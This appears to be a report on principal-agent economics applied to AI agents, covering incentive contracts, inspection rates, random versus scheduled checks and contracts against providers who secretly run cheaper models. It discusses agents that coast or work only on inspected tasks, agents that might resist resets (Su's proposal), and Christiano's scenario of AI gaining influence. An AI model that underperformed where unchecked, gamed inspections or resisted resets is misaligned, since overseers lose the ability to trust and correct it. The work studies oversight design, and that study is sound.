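Sannikov finds that the agent works harder and the principal earns more when the best contract can rely on long-term incentives such as these, which is not always possible. He cites Lazear's study of windscreen fitters at Safelite, where productivity rose by 44% after the firm introduced piece rates. Until then, only dismissal and promotion had motivated the workers, and Sannikov suggests that neither mattered much in that job.

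A principal that pays a fixed wage has to rely on monitoring and the threat of dismissal. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) analyses what evidence about effort such a principal should gather. The principal does best by looking only for bad news and dismissing the agent permanently as soon as any arrives. As the employment goes on, bad news becomes rarer and more precise. A customer on a flat subscription to an AI service is in a comparable position, since it can cancel but cannot vary the price.

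A long relationship also gives the principal better evidence, as Holmstrom (1999) explains, because a longer series of results allows more accurate inferences about effort. In the worked example, a coasting agent is five times as likely to fail a given task as a working one, but working agents sometimes fail too, so one failure proves little. Over a hundred tasks, a working agent averages 90 successes and a coasting agent 50, so the two are very hard to confuse. An agent that coasts on only ten of the hundred tasks is harder to detect, because it averages 86. To catch it without punishing bad luck, the principal must set its pass mark close to 90 and wait for a long record.

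*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) uses "review strategies", in which the principal judges the agent on its results over many periods, to show that two sufficiently patient parties can come as close as they like to an efficient outcome. An AI agent may complete a hundred tasks in a day, so the review need not take long. It only works if the tasks are similar and the supplier does not replace the model partway through.

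### Two AI agents, one deployment

For a deployed model, the promised reward has to be access or further work. Tian works out an example in which two AI agents compete for a single future deployment. Each agent *i* chooses a level of performance *a*ᵢ, at a cost to itself of *a*ᵢ²/2, and receives nothing for it at the time. The designer then deploys agent 1 with probability

½ + *μ*(*a*₁ − *a*₂),

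and otherwise deploys agent 2. Here *μ* measures how strongly performance affects the choice. Deployment is worth *B* to either agent, and each multiplies future gains by a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1.

As an agent's performance *a*ᵢ rises, its expected future gain grows at the rate *δBμ* and its cost at the rate *a*ᵢ. Each agent therefore chooses *a*ᵢ = *δBμ*, whatever the other does. A designer can get a desired performance level *â* by setting *μ* = *â*/(*δB*), as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

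Suppose *B* is 2, *μ* is 0.25 and the agents do not discount the future. Each chooses a performance of 0.5, which costs it 0.125. Since they perform equally well, each has an even chance of deployment and an expected payoff of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The designer gets both agents' work for a prize that only one receives. If neither agent made any effort, each would expect 1, so both would gain by agreeing to do nothing. In Tian's model they choose separately and cannot make such an agreement. Two copies of the same model might find it easier to act alike than two employees, though this would also depend on whether they could trust each other.

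Tian assumes that everyone can observe performance and that the designer will stick to the announced rule. The example also requires each agent to prefer its own deployment to its rival's. If an agent does not care which one the designer deploys, *B* is zero and the agent exerts no effort.

### Making an agent's identity worth keeping

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes giving something to lose to personal AI agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a long-term memory, and that work for the same person for weeks or months. Each agent's record of verified results would determine its later resources, including which model it runs on, how much computation it may use and which tools it may operate. The system would also score each agent's *identity continuity* from 0 to 1, based on how long it has served and how much of its memory it retains. A reset would set the score to zero.

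Su treats identity continuity as the source of the agent's discount factor. If an agent's memory and position will survive until next month, its behaviour now can depend on next month's rewards. In the two-task example, a discount factor of *δ* makes the second task worth 12.5*δ* to the agent when it starts the first, so the first success payment must be 25 − 12.5*δ*. If the principal resets the agent after every task, *δ* is zero and the payment goes back to 25.

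Su also derives the minimum discount factor at which an agent will keep working under a permanent threat of losing its bonus. The formula sets this minimum too low for most tasks, because it assumes that the principal always catches an agent that coasts and never punishes one that works. For an endless series of the tasks in the worked example, with a payment of 12.5 for each success and dismissal after any failure, the formula gives a minimum of 0.8. But a working agent fails one task in ten and a coasting agent succeeds at half, so no discount factor below 1 is enough at that payment. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 13.75 per success.

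Su sets out the conditions on which the proposal depends. The principal must control the reward, and the agent must be able to observe it before acting. The reward must depend on verified results rather than the agent's own report. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, must also "consume" the incentive, meaning that the reward changes either what the agent can do or what it gets from doing it. A larger budget that the agent cannot spend has no effect, and neither does a promotion that changes nothing about its next task. Telling the agent in its instructions that good work will be rewarded may influence it, but only as any other text might.

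Su's test for the last condition is too easy to pass. It changes one element of the arrangement, such as the amount of computation, and checks whether the principal's return changes. But more computation can improve results even if the agent does not know why it received it. To find out whether the prospect of a reward motivates the agent, one would have to keep this month's resources fixed, change only what next month's resources depend on, and see whether this month's work improves. Su's simulations cannot show whether real models would respond this way, because a response to tenure is built into the simulator.

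An agent that did respond to this reward might also resist a reset, and Su accepts that the design has to limit incentives for self-preservation.

### Does a copy feel the loss?

When a firm dismisses an employee, the employee loses a job and the firm gets a different person. When it deletes one instance of an AI agent and starts another from the same model, it is unclear whether the agent loses anything comparable or whether the firm gets a different agent.

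If the agent is the company that supplies the model, replacing one copy with another costs the supplier nothing, because it earns the same from both. To penalize the supplier, the customer has to reduce its payments or move to a competitor.

How much a deployed model loses in a reset depends on what its behaviour is directed at. Su counts a reset as a complete loss of continuity, which is right for an agent that acts to preserve its own memory, tenure and permissions. But an agent directed at some result in the world, such as closing as many support tickets as possible, loses little if a copy carries on with the same goal. Suppose an agent values a copy's future at a fraction *k* of its own. It then loses only (1 − *k*) × 12.5 if dismissed, and the first success payment in the two-task example rises from 12.5 to 12.5 + 12.5*k*. If *k* is 1, the payment is 25 again and the principal's total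 falls from 146.25 back to 135, so the principal no longer benefits from being able to replace the agent for free.

Replacing an agent with a new copy doesn't improve the selection of agents either. A principal who dismisses a poor worker can hope that the next one will be better, whereas a copy has the same abilities and tendencies as the original. A restart may still help if the problem came from something in the old instance's memory, but this is a repair and would work just as well if the agent were indifferent to it. If the firm wants a sanction that sets back a goal shared by all the copies, it could withdraw permissions from all of them or switch to a different model, but both cost the firm more than a restart.

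### Agents that look back instead of ahead

All of these arrangements assume that the agent anticipates the future. Many algorithms instead choose whatever has earned the most so far. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues study what a principal should offer such an agent over many rounds. They focus on *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff to date is clearly lower than another's.

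For projects that either succeed or fail, the principal's best plan is to offer one well-chosen contract for part of the time and then pay nothing. In one example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent has three options.

| Agent's effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round, either by paying 1/3 for a success, which brings medium effort, or by paying 2/3, which brings high effort. If the principal instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for a success during the first half of the rounds, the agent makes a high effort and gains about 1/6 per round. Medium effort would have gained it about as much, so the total gains from the two effort levels are almost equal at the halfway point.

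Then the principal stops paying. High effort now loses the agent 1/2 per round and quickly falls behind. Medium effort loses only 1/6 per round, so its credit lasts until the end, and the agent keeps making a medium effort without pay. The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 5/12, a quarter more than any fixed contract could earn. The agent ends up with about zero.

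A forward-looking agent would stop working as soon as the payments stopped. A principal should therefore pay such an agent late, so that it always has something to lose, but may gain by paying a mean-based learner early. The running account would fail with a mean-based learner, which would bear an effort cost of 10 on every task without being paid and would start shirking long before the final payment.

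Early payment does not always increase the principal's profit. In this report's two-option example, the principal could pay 50 per success for the first half of a long series of tasks and nothing afterwards, and a mean-based learner would work throughout. But the principal would average 45 per task in the first half and 90 in the second, for an overall average of 67.5, the same as before. In the example of Guruganesh and colleagues, the principal gains because the agent falls back to the medium option. The agent does not always lose, since Guruganesh and colleagues also construct cases in which both parties do better than under the best unchanging contract.

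A more careful learner is immune to the manipulation. It looks back at the rounds in which it chose each action and asks whether a different action would have served it better. In the second half of the example, it would notice that medium effort had cost it 1/6 every time and earned nothing. Against learners with this property, known as *no-swap-regret*, the principal can do no better than the best unchanging contract. The manipulation also requires the principal to know roughly when the relationship will end. The wider the range of possible end dates, the smaller the advantage the principal can guarantee.

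A language model may resemble either kind of agent, depending on when the principal deals with it. During training, it is closer to an agent that learns from past payoffs. After training, its parameters are fixed, so missing payments no longer change them, and the model may keep working without payment indefinitely. A deployed model can still read a contract's terms and reason about what will follow, and if it keeps notes between tasks, it can also record that the payments have stopped. Experiments are needed to show how far real models respond to such terms.

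## How much of a task to inspect

A principal that sees only results has to leave the agent a rent or make future work depend on success. It can also inspect the work itself. Inspection takes time or money, but it makes low effort less attractive to the agent, so the principal can offer a smaller reward for success. The principal should keep adding inspections as long as each one costs less than the rent it saves.

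### Paying for inspection instead of rent

Suppose the principal in the worked example inspects the task with probability *m*, at a cost of *c* per inspection. An inspection always shows whether the agent made the effort. If the agent coasted, the principal cancels the success payment. A coasting agent therefore collects *s* only if the task succeeds and no inspection takes place, so the agent works if

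0.9*s* − 10 ≥ 0.5(1 − *m*)*s*,

which gives *s* ≥ 10/(0.4 + 0.5*m*). Without inspection the payment is 25, as before. If the principal always inspects, the payment falls to 11.1, which on average just covers the agent's effort and leaves no rent.

The principal's expected cost, including inspections, is

9/(0.4 + 0.5*m*) + *cm*.

The first inspections save the most. Raising *m* from 0 to 0.1 cuts the agent's expected pay by 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts it by only 0.6. The total of expected pay and inspection costs is lowest at *m* = 2√(4.5/*c*) − 0.8, as long as this is between 0 and 1. If an inspection costs 9, the best *m* is about 0.61. The principal should never inspect if an inspection costs more than about 28, and should always inspect if it costs less than about 5.6.

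| Inspection, at a cost of 9 each | Success payment | Agent's rent | Expected cost of inspection | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| 61% of the time | 14.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 71.7 |
| Always | 11.1 | 0 | 9 | 71 |

The principal gains 4.2 by inspecting 61% of the time, but the agent loses 9.8. The rent was only a transfer between them, while inspection uses up real resources, so inspecting leaves them jointly worse off here. Inspection can benefit them jointly on smaller tasks, because it lowers the task value above which the principal would pay for effort from 56.25 to about 46, so some tasks get effort that they would otherwise have missed.

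The principal can spend less by waiting for the result and inspecting only successes. A failed task earns the agent nothing, so inspecting it saves no payment. The threat to a coasting agent stays the same, and the expected cost of inspection falls to 0.9*cm*. If each inspection costs 9, the principal would inspect 69% of successes, and its total cost would fall from 18.3 to 17.7. The saving is small because an agent that works hard rarely fails. On a task that succeeded only 30% of the time with effort, the same rule would avoid 70% of the inspections.

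In the bug-fixing example, inspection can make the agent take care to avoid damage, which no payment for passing the tests could do. If the principal inspects every fix that passes, and inspection shows whether the agent took care, a payment of 22.2 is enough to produce careful work. The principal's expected payoff is then about 47, compared with 35 if it offers no success payment and 45 if it restricts the agent's access to the program.

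### Larger tasks

If the task is *n* times as large, with the same probabilities, success is worth 100*n* and effort costs the agent 10*n*. The best inspection rate becomes 2√(4.5*n*/*c*) − 0.8, again limited to between 0 and 1. It depends only on the ratio of the task's size to the cost of an inspection. The table below assumes that the principal decides whether to inspect before it sees the result.

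| Size of task | Inspection always costs 9 | Inspection costs 9*n* | Inspection costs 9*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20%, rent 4 | 61%, rent 1.4 | 100%, no rent |
| Original | 61%, rent 2.7 | 61%, rent 2.7 | 61%, rent 2.7 |
| Double | 100%, no rent | 61%, rent 5.5 | 20%, rent 16 |
| Four times | 100%, no rent | 61%, rent 10.9 | 0%, rent 50 |

Some automated checks take the same time whatever the agent wrote. Reading everything an agent has changed takes time roughly in proportion to the amount. If the inspector has to check how each part of the work affects every other part, the time may grow with the square of the number of parts. In that case the principal should inspect large tasks less than small ones, even though more is at stake. A principal whose delegated tasks grew as fast as METR's time horizon has since 2024 would move from the top of this table to the bottom in about nine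 months.

### What verification costs

Verification may become the main limit on what AI agents contribute to the economy, according to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback latency / experience.

Feedback latency is the time until the true result is known, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. Long delays are expensive in this model even if the inspector spends little time on the task, because someone has to answer for the result until it is known. Experienced inspectors can judge sooner how things will turn out, but Catalini and colleagues add that if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, verification by the most experienced people costs more overall.

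The model treats a task as verifiable if this cost is below a budget *B*. In the worked example, *B* is about 28 for the original task and 28*n* for a larger one, because inspection is worthwhile at any cost below those values. The example also suggests that a strict division between verifiable and unverifiable tasks is too simple, because over much of the range of costs below *B*, the best choice is to inspect some of the time. Catalini and colleagues expect sampling to replace full checks as deployment grows.

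Their central prediction is that AI agents' ability to do tasks will outgrow people's ability to verify the work. This follows largely from how they set up the model. Computing power appears in the formula for the cost of automating a task but not in the formula for the cost of verifying it, so more computing power widens the gap. They also assume that automation removes the routine work through which junior staff gain experience, which would make verification more expensive later. The curves they plot illustrate the model and do not come from data.

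The cited measurements come from other studies and mostly concern related matters. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with a loss of training for future inspectors, but it doesn't measure the cost of checking an agent's work or how quickly that cost grows with the task.

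Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues cite mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can test an answer without understanding how the system found it. For these, the cost of inspection may grow more slowly than the task. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about using one AI system to verify another.

An inspector has limited hours, so the share of tasks inspected falls as agents submit more, even if each task is no harder to check. An engineer who can inspect 60 tasks a day covers 60% of them when agents submit 100, and the worked example then implies a rent of 2.9 per task. If the agents submit 600, the engineer covers 10% and the rent rises to 10 per task.

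### Letting a cheap signal decide

Inspecting only successes saves money by using free information to decide when to pay for more. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a user who buys text or code from an AI provider. The user can't see which model produced the answer, so the provider may substitute a cheaper one. The provider is the agent, and its possible actions are the models it could run, each with its own running cost.

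The user first sees a cheap signal, such as the length of the answer or the results of a few tests. An *adaptive contract* states in advance which signals will lead to a detailed evaluation. It also sets the provider's payment for each signal if no evaluation follows, and for each evaluation result. Payments cannot be negative. Saig and colleagues also assume that running a more expensive model makes better signals and better evaluation results relatively more likely.

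The cost of evaluation can remove the user's whole gain. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 and yields the user 2, a free model yields nothing, and the cheap signal is the same for both. An evaluation that costs 1 reveals which model the provider ran. The user ends up with nothing whether it pays 1 for the evaluation and 1 to the provider or accepts the free model. In an ordinary contract without inspection costs, paying the provider a fixed share of the proceeds would always leave the user part of any joint gain.

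Finding the best adaptive contract is harder than finding an ordinary one because the user has to choose a set of signals to evaluate. With 20 possible signals there are more than a million such sets. Once the user fixes the set, a linear program gives the best payments. Saig and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best contract efficiently in two situations:

- The provider has only a few models to choose from. The user then never needs to evaluate more signals than there are models, which leaves far fewer sets to try.
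- The cheap signal and the detailed result are independent once the provider has chosen its model, as when the user draws a second random batch of tests. To induce the most expensive model, the user then needs to pay for at most one signal and one result.

Outside these situations, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even getting within a constant factor of the best result is NP-hard. The proof uses an agent with many possible shortcuts, each of which an evaluation could expose after either of two signals. The user wants the cheapest set of signals that gives every shortcut some chance of exposure, which is a version of a well-known hard problem. A firm may therefore have to settle for a simple inspection rule without knowing how much better it could do.

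Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from two benchmark datasets. The first, AlpacaEval, contains answers to 805 prompts. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer had at least 250 characters, and the detailed evaluation was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the user.

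The best contract evaluates only short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, and $0.03 for a long answer without evaluating it. This leads the provider to use GPT-4o, and since only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, the user rarely buys an evaluation. The user expects to gain $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt. When the researchers resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, mostly by 1.5% to 21%. It was also better when evaluation cost five times as much or one-fifth as much.

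In this experiment, a human comparison cost $0.30 and a GPT-4o answer cost less than half a cent, so checking an answer cost about sixty times as much as producing it. The provider's expected pay is about five cents per answer, roughly ten times its cost of producing one, so it still earns a large rent.

These calculations show how a provider should respond to the contract, but no actual provider worked under it. They also assume the provider can choose only its model, when a real provider could also add an instruction to keep every answer under 250 characters. If GPT-4o's short answers still won 46% of their comparisons, the provider's expected pay would rise to about 22 cents and the user's gain would fall to about $0.40, mostly because the user would have to evaluate every answer.

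The second set of data came from SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix reported software bugs. The provider chose among six OpenAI models. GPT-5 solved 65% of the problems and GPT-5 mini solved 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost, so the provider would be tempted to use the smaller model. If the user based payment on a single test, the formula from the worked example implies that the provider's rent would be about ten times the cost of running GPT-5. More tests make it easier to tell which of the two models the provider used.

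Suppose a user runs two initial tests and can then run eight more. If tests are cheap, the user should run the eight after the code passes both initial tests. If tests cost more, the user should run them only after the code fails both, and at still higher costs, not at all. GPT-5's code would pass both initial tests 42% of the time and fail both 12% of the time, so the second policy requires far fewer extra tests. At one assumed price per test, the best design was three initial tests followed by 17 more.

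### Whether the principal will really inspect

These calculations assume that the principal inspects as often as it promised. But if the contract works and the agent always makes the effort, inspections never find anything. After a successful task, the principal would rather save the 9 that an inspection costs, and an agent that expects this will not make the effort.

Suppose the principal can bind itself to the success payment but not to the inspections. The agent must then coast often enough to make inspection worthwhile, and the principal must inspect often enough to make effort worthwhile. If the principal inspects half of all successes, the payment that leaves the agent indifferent between working and coasting is 15.4. An inspection saves the principal this amount if the agent coasted. If the agent coasts with probability *q*, the chance that it coasted on a task that succeeded is 0.5*q*/(0.9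 − 0.4*q*). The principal is willing to inspect at random only if

15.4 × 0.5*q*/(0.9 − 0.4*q*) = *c*.

The agent must coast 21% of the time when inspection costs 2, and 72% of the time when inspection costs 9.

| Cost of an inspection | Agent coasts | Principal's gain, inspecting half of successes without commitment | Principal's gain with commitment, at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 69.0 | 78.2 |
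| 9 | 72% | 51.9 | 72.3 |

A principal that pays 25 and never inspects expects 67.5. Inspecting without commitment is therefore only slightly better than never inspecting when an inspection costs 2, and much worse when it costs 9. If the principal had to decide whether to inspect before seeing the result, it would never inspect at a cost of 9. Even if it knew the agent had coasted, inspecting would save it only 7.7 on average, because half of the tasks on which the agent coasts fail anyway.

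The principal can avoid this problem by making the payment depend on whether it inspected. Suppose it pays 11.1 for a success that passes inspection, nothing for one that fails, and 21 for one it does not inspect. Inspecting now costs the principal 9 but reduces the payment by 9.9, so it inspects every success, and the agent works. The principal's expected cost is 18.1, slightly more than the 17.7 it would pay with commitment. Saig and colleagues use the same method to prove that a principal who cannot commit to inspections can do at least as well as with any fixed inspection rule. The agent must be able to tell whether an inspection took place. Otherwise, the principal would claim to have inspected and pay the lower amount.

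With full commitment, however, there is no best contract, because the principal can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more for each success that passes. It could promise to inspect 1% of successes, pay 1,111 for each one that passes and pay nothing for the rest. The agent would work and earn no rent, and inspections would cost the principal less than 0.1 on average. Inspecting 0.1% and paying 11,111 would cost even less. An agent with any aversion to risk would refuse these terms, and few principals could afford the payment. To exclude such contracts, Saig and colleagues assume either that the principal cannot commit to inspections or that an inspection can never raise the payment. The best rate of 61% in the worked example relies on the second assumption.

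Random inspection can still lower the principal's expected cost if an inspection can never raise the payment, or if the principal cannot commit to inspections but may pay more after one. In one case that Saig and colleagues solved by computer, the expected cost is 6.6 if the principal always inspects after the better of two signals. Under the first assumption, inspecting after that signal 62.5% of the time lowers the cost to 6.375. Under the second, inspecting 52.5% of the time lowers it to 6.315.

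A firm that uses AI agents can partly commit to random inspections by building them into the software that accepts the agents' work, though someone in the firm can usually switch them off. Commitment is less of a problem for a developer training a model, because training responds to actual inspections rather than to announcements of them.

### Whether more capable agents earn larger rents

If inspection becomes harder as agents become more capable, the agents might take a growing share of what they produce. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that this would lead to disaster. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, some seek influence for themselves, and people gradually lose control. Hanson took this to mean that agency problems would grow so fast with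 capability that people would end up worse off than before.

Hanson thinks it more likely that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the amount of delegation. If people delegate twice as much and get twice as much value, they also lose about twice as much to agency problems. Researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, such as noisier results, more hidden actions and agents that can coordinate, but Hanson says they have not found that smarter agents are worse. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, who he suspects would do better with more capable ones. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

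The worked example supports him in one respect. Suppose a more capable agent succeeds 80% of the time when it coasts and 99% of the time when it works, and effort still costs it 10. The rent needed to make it work rises from 12.5 to 42. But the principal can instead pay nothing, let the agent coast and expect 80, more than the 67.5 it got from the weaker agent.

Rents grow in proportion to activity only if inspection costs do too. If those costs grow with the square of the task's size, doubling the task raises the rent from 2.7 to 16. The rent is still limited, because the principal can stop inspecting, pay a rent of 12.5 per unit of size, and keep 67.5. Costlier inspection can therefore make rents grow faster than activity for a time, but in this example it cannot make delegation worse than doing nothing.

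Competition between agents would not necessarily remove the rent, even though AI systems are cheap to copy. An agent that offered to work for a success payment of 20 would coast once it had the job, so the principal would have no reason to accept. Competition could remove the rent if agents could pay for the job in advance, but limited liability rules this out.

The main weakness in Hanson's argument is that it relies on models in which perfectly rational agents choose from a short list of actions that the principal also knows. All models simplify, but this assumption matters because one of the main worries about advanced AI is that it will find harmful actions nobody anticipated. Few models make the principal less rational than the agent, so the literature has hardly tested what happens as the gap in rationality widens.

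In the bug-fixing example, suppose the damage would cost the firm 300 and the firm does not know that it is possible. The firm pays 25 for passing the tests and expects to gain 67.5, but it loses 52.5 on average. The agent's rent is still only 12.5, because rent measures what the agent gains, which may be far less than what the principal loses. A model of this kind cannot settle whether a real system has such actions open to it, because the modeller has to assume the answer.

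Hanson's argument also depends on institutions that enforce agreements. Most of the economic literature assumes a court that can enforce the contract, but Edward V of England had no such protection in 1483, when he was twelve and his uncle and protector, Richard, took the throne from him. Such cases do not show that capable advisers are worse than incompetent ones. Advisers have deposed adult rulers as well, so one would need to compare how often this happened to child and adult rulers.

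Christiano's scenario may not require unusually large rents. AI systems that earned ordinary rents and kept them could gain influence over time, even as people benefited from each task they delegated. Hanson accepts that AIs might come to own most capital this way, but he considers that a separate and familiar concern. The scenario also requires systems that can keep what they earn, and a model cannot do so if the firm resets it after every task.

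## When to inspect, and who inspects

The inspection rates in the worked example deter coasting only if the agent cannot tell which tasks the principal will inspect. When each inspection cost 9, the principal did best to inspect 61% of tasks and pay 14.1 for a success. Suppose it announced which 61 of the next 100 tasks it would inspect. The agent would work on those and coast on the other 39, and the principal would expect 43 instead of 77 from each task the agent coasted on. Yet many real inspections follow a published timetable. American airlines, for example, must check their aircraft after a set number of flight hours.

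### Surprise checks and scheduled reviews

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when each approach is best. The agent in the model is a firm whose product is either good or bad at any moment. Quality stays the same for a while and then is redrawn at random. The harder the firm works, the more likely the new draw is good. Customers cannot see quality, so the firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the probability they assign to the product being good. An inspection costs the principal a fixed sum and reveals the current quality to everyone, but the principal does not impose fines.

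Effort today benefits the firm only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. Let λ be the rate at which chance redraws quality, *r* the interest rate, and *k* the cost of effort relative to what a perfect reputation earns. The firm makes full effort at time *t* if

E[e^(−(*r* + λ)(*T* − *t*))] ≥ *k*(*r* + λ)/λ,

where *T* is the date of the next inspection. If the interest rate is zero, this means that today's quality must have a chance of at least *k* of surviving until the next inspection.

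Suppose quality is redrawn at random once a month on average, and *k* is one half. Scheduled inspections can then be at most 21 days apart, because quality has an even chance of surviving 21 days. As an inspection approaches, the chance that quality survives until then rises towards 1, and the firm has much more reason to work than it needs. If inspections instead arrive at random, once a month on average and with the same probability every day, that chance stays at one half, and the principal needs an average of 12 inspections a year instead of 17. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant random rate is the cheapest way to maintain full effort when deterrence is the only purpose.

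The principal may also want to know the quality for its own sake, as a regulator does when it helps parents choose a school. The day after an inspection, quality has probably not changed, so the principal would learn almost nothing by inspecting again and should wait until uncertainty has built up. If the firm would work hard anyway, the principal should therefore inspect on a timetable.

When both aims matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. In the example, the principal might wait 10 days after an inspection, then inspect the firm again with a probability of 40%, and otherwise switch to random inspections that average one a month. The probability must be higher if the wait is longer, and it reaches 100% at 21 days. A regulator with many firms can run this policy with two lists, one of recently inspected firms and one of firms it inspects at random.

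Varas and colleagues find that random inspection becomes more attractive as inspections or effort become more expensive, and when quality is short-lived. How carefully an AI agent does one task may have no effect on the next, so random checks are better for monitoring its care. A fixed model's abilities last until someone replaces it, so a principal can measure them on a schedule, for example at each release. But a supplier can switch models in seconds, so a scheduled test of which model it is running would invite *window dressing*, which is effort made just to pass an expected inspection.

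They also cite a field experiment in which injury rates fell 9.4% at companies subject to random workplace safety inspections, compared with uninspected companies. The experiment is evidence that inspections work, but it does not compare random inspections with scheduled ones.

The best timing also depends on what the work achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, with an agent who loses the job if an inspection finds shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly speeds up the breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays the breakdown. On this result, a firm would inspect an AI agent at regular intervals if it is searching for a proof, and at random times if it is keeping a server running. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that fixed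 inspection cycles are best when the agent can report its own failures, with inspections suspended while a reported failure lasts.

Random inspection is harder to commit to than a timetable, because a single day without an inspection doesn't show whether the principal kept its word. Varas and colleagues suggest that a principal with many agents could commit to inspecting a fixed fraction of them each period. A firm that runs hundreds of AI agents could do this fairly easily.

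### When the user can leave at any time

A customer of an AI service can usually cancel at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that contracts that work well for a fixed term can fail when the customer has this freedom. As in the adaptive contracts of Saig and colleagues, the agent is the supplier, which may run a cheaper model than the one it promised. The customer sees whether each task succeeds and pays when the relationship ends. In terms of the worked example, the supplier is working when it runs the promised model and coasting when it runs the cheaper one.

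Paying 25 for each success fails if the user leaves as soon as one task succeeds. The supplier then collects 25 once, whichever model it runs, but working costs it 11.1 on average before the first success and coasting costs nothing. A larger payment does not help, because the supplier would receive it either way. More generally, the supplier will run the promised model for such a user only if the ratio of the two models' success rates is at least the ratio of their costs. On a leaderboard of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 1.22 times as many tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.4 times as much.

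If both sides know the number of tasks, the contract with the lowest expected pay rewards the supplier only if every task succeeds. With two tasks and a supplier that decides once whether to work on both or coast on both, the user pays 35.7 if both succeed. Its expected payment is 28.9, compared with 45 if it pays 25 per success. But if the relationship has no fixed end and the user leaves after the first failure, the final record always contains a failure, so the supplier never gets paid and coasts.

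A limit on the number of tasks does not solve the problem. Suppose the contract pays 25 if the relationship ends after one successful task, and 35.7 if it ends after two successful tasks. The user can follow four rules for leaving. The table gives the supplier's expected gain under each rule, for this contract and for one that pays 35.7 in either case.

| When the user leaves | Pays 25 or 35.7: work | Pays 25 or 35.7: coast | Always pays 35.7: work | Always pays 35.7: coast |
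|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 12.5 | 12.5 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| After two tasks | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| After one task if it succeeds, otherwise after two | 11.5 | 12.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 |
| After one task if it fails, otherwise after two | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Under the first contract, the supplier would coast if it expected the user to leave after an early success, but under the second it never does better by coasting than by working.

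The second contract is an *anytime contract*. The user pays a fixed sum if the final record is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one, and otherwise pays nothing. The user can check this by keeping a score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, because a coasting supplier is less likely to succeed. Each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.1, which is 5. The user pays if the score is 1 or less when the user leaves. A failure on the first task raises the score to 5, and three successes in a row then lower it to 0.86.

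This score is an *e-process*, a running measure of the evidence against a claim, here the claim that the supplier is running the promised model. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim at fair odds. If the claim is true, the gambler does not gain on average, since 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 1, no matter how he chooses when to stop. The chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is then at most one in twenty. If the supplier coasts, the score multiplies by 2.8 per task on average. An ordinary statistical test designed for 100 tasks gives no such guarantee if the user checks the result after every task and stops when it looks bad.

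Velasevic and colleagues prove that a contract of this form keeps the supplier honest under every exit rule in a given class, with the lowest possible maximum payment. For each exit rule, they divide the extra cost of the promised model by the *total variation distance* between the records the two models would produce, which measures how easily the models can be told apart from their records. The required payment is the largest of these values. For two tasks, it is 20/0.56 = 35.7. Covering every exit rule in the class raises the expected payment for a user who leaves after one task from 22.5 to 32.1.

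The contract is also hard on an honest supplier, who gets nothing if the user leaves just after an early failure. The user can instead set a higher cutoff and make a larger payment whenever the score is below it. With a cutoff of 20, an honest supplier has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid. In the worked example, however, the cutoff must stay below 5, because otherwise a user who left after one task would pay regardless of the result and the supplier would coast. For the two Claude models above, one failure multiplies the score by only 1.28, so the cutoff must stay below 1.28, and the general guarantee then only limits an honest supplier's chance of going unpaid to about 78%. Treating a month's tasks as a single step would help, since a month's results are stronger evidence of which model the supplier ran.

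A user who does not know how often the cheaper model succeeds can build a score from the promised success rate alone. If that rate is 0.9, the user chooses a stake, say 2, and multiplies the score by 1 + 2 × (0.9 − *x*), where *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The multiplier is therefore 0.8 after a success and 2.8 after a failure. But someone still has to estimate both models' success rates and costs to set the payment.

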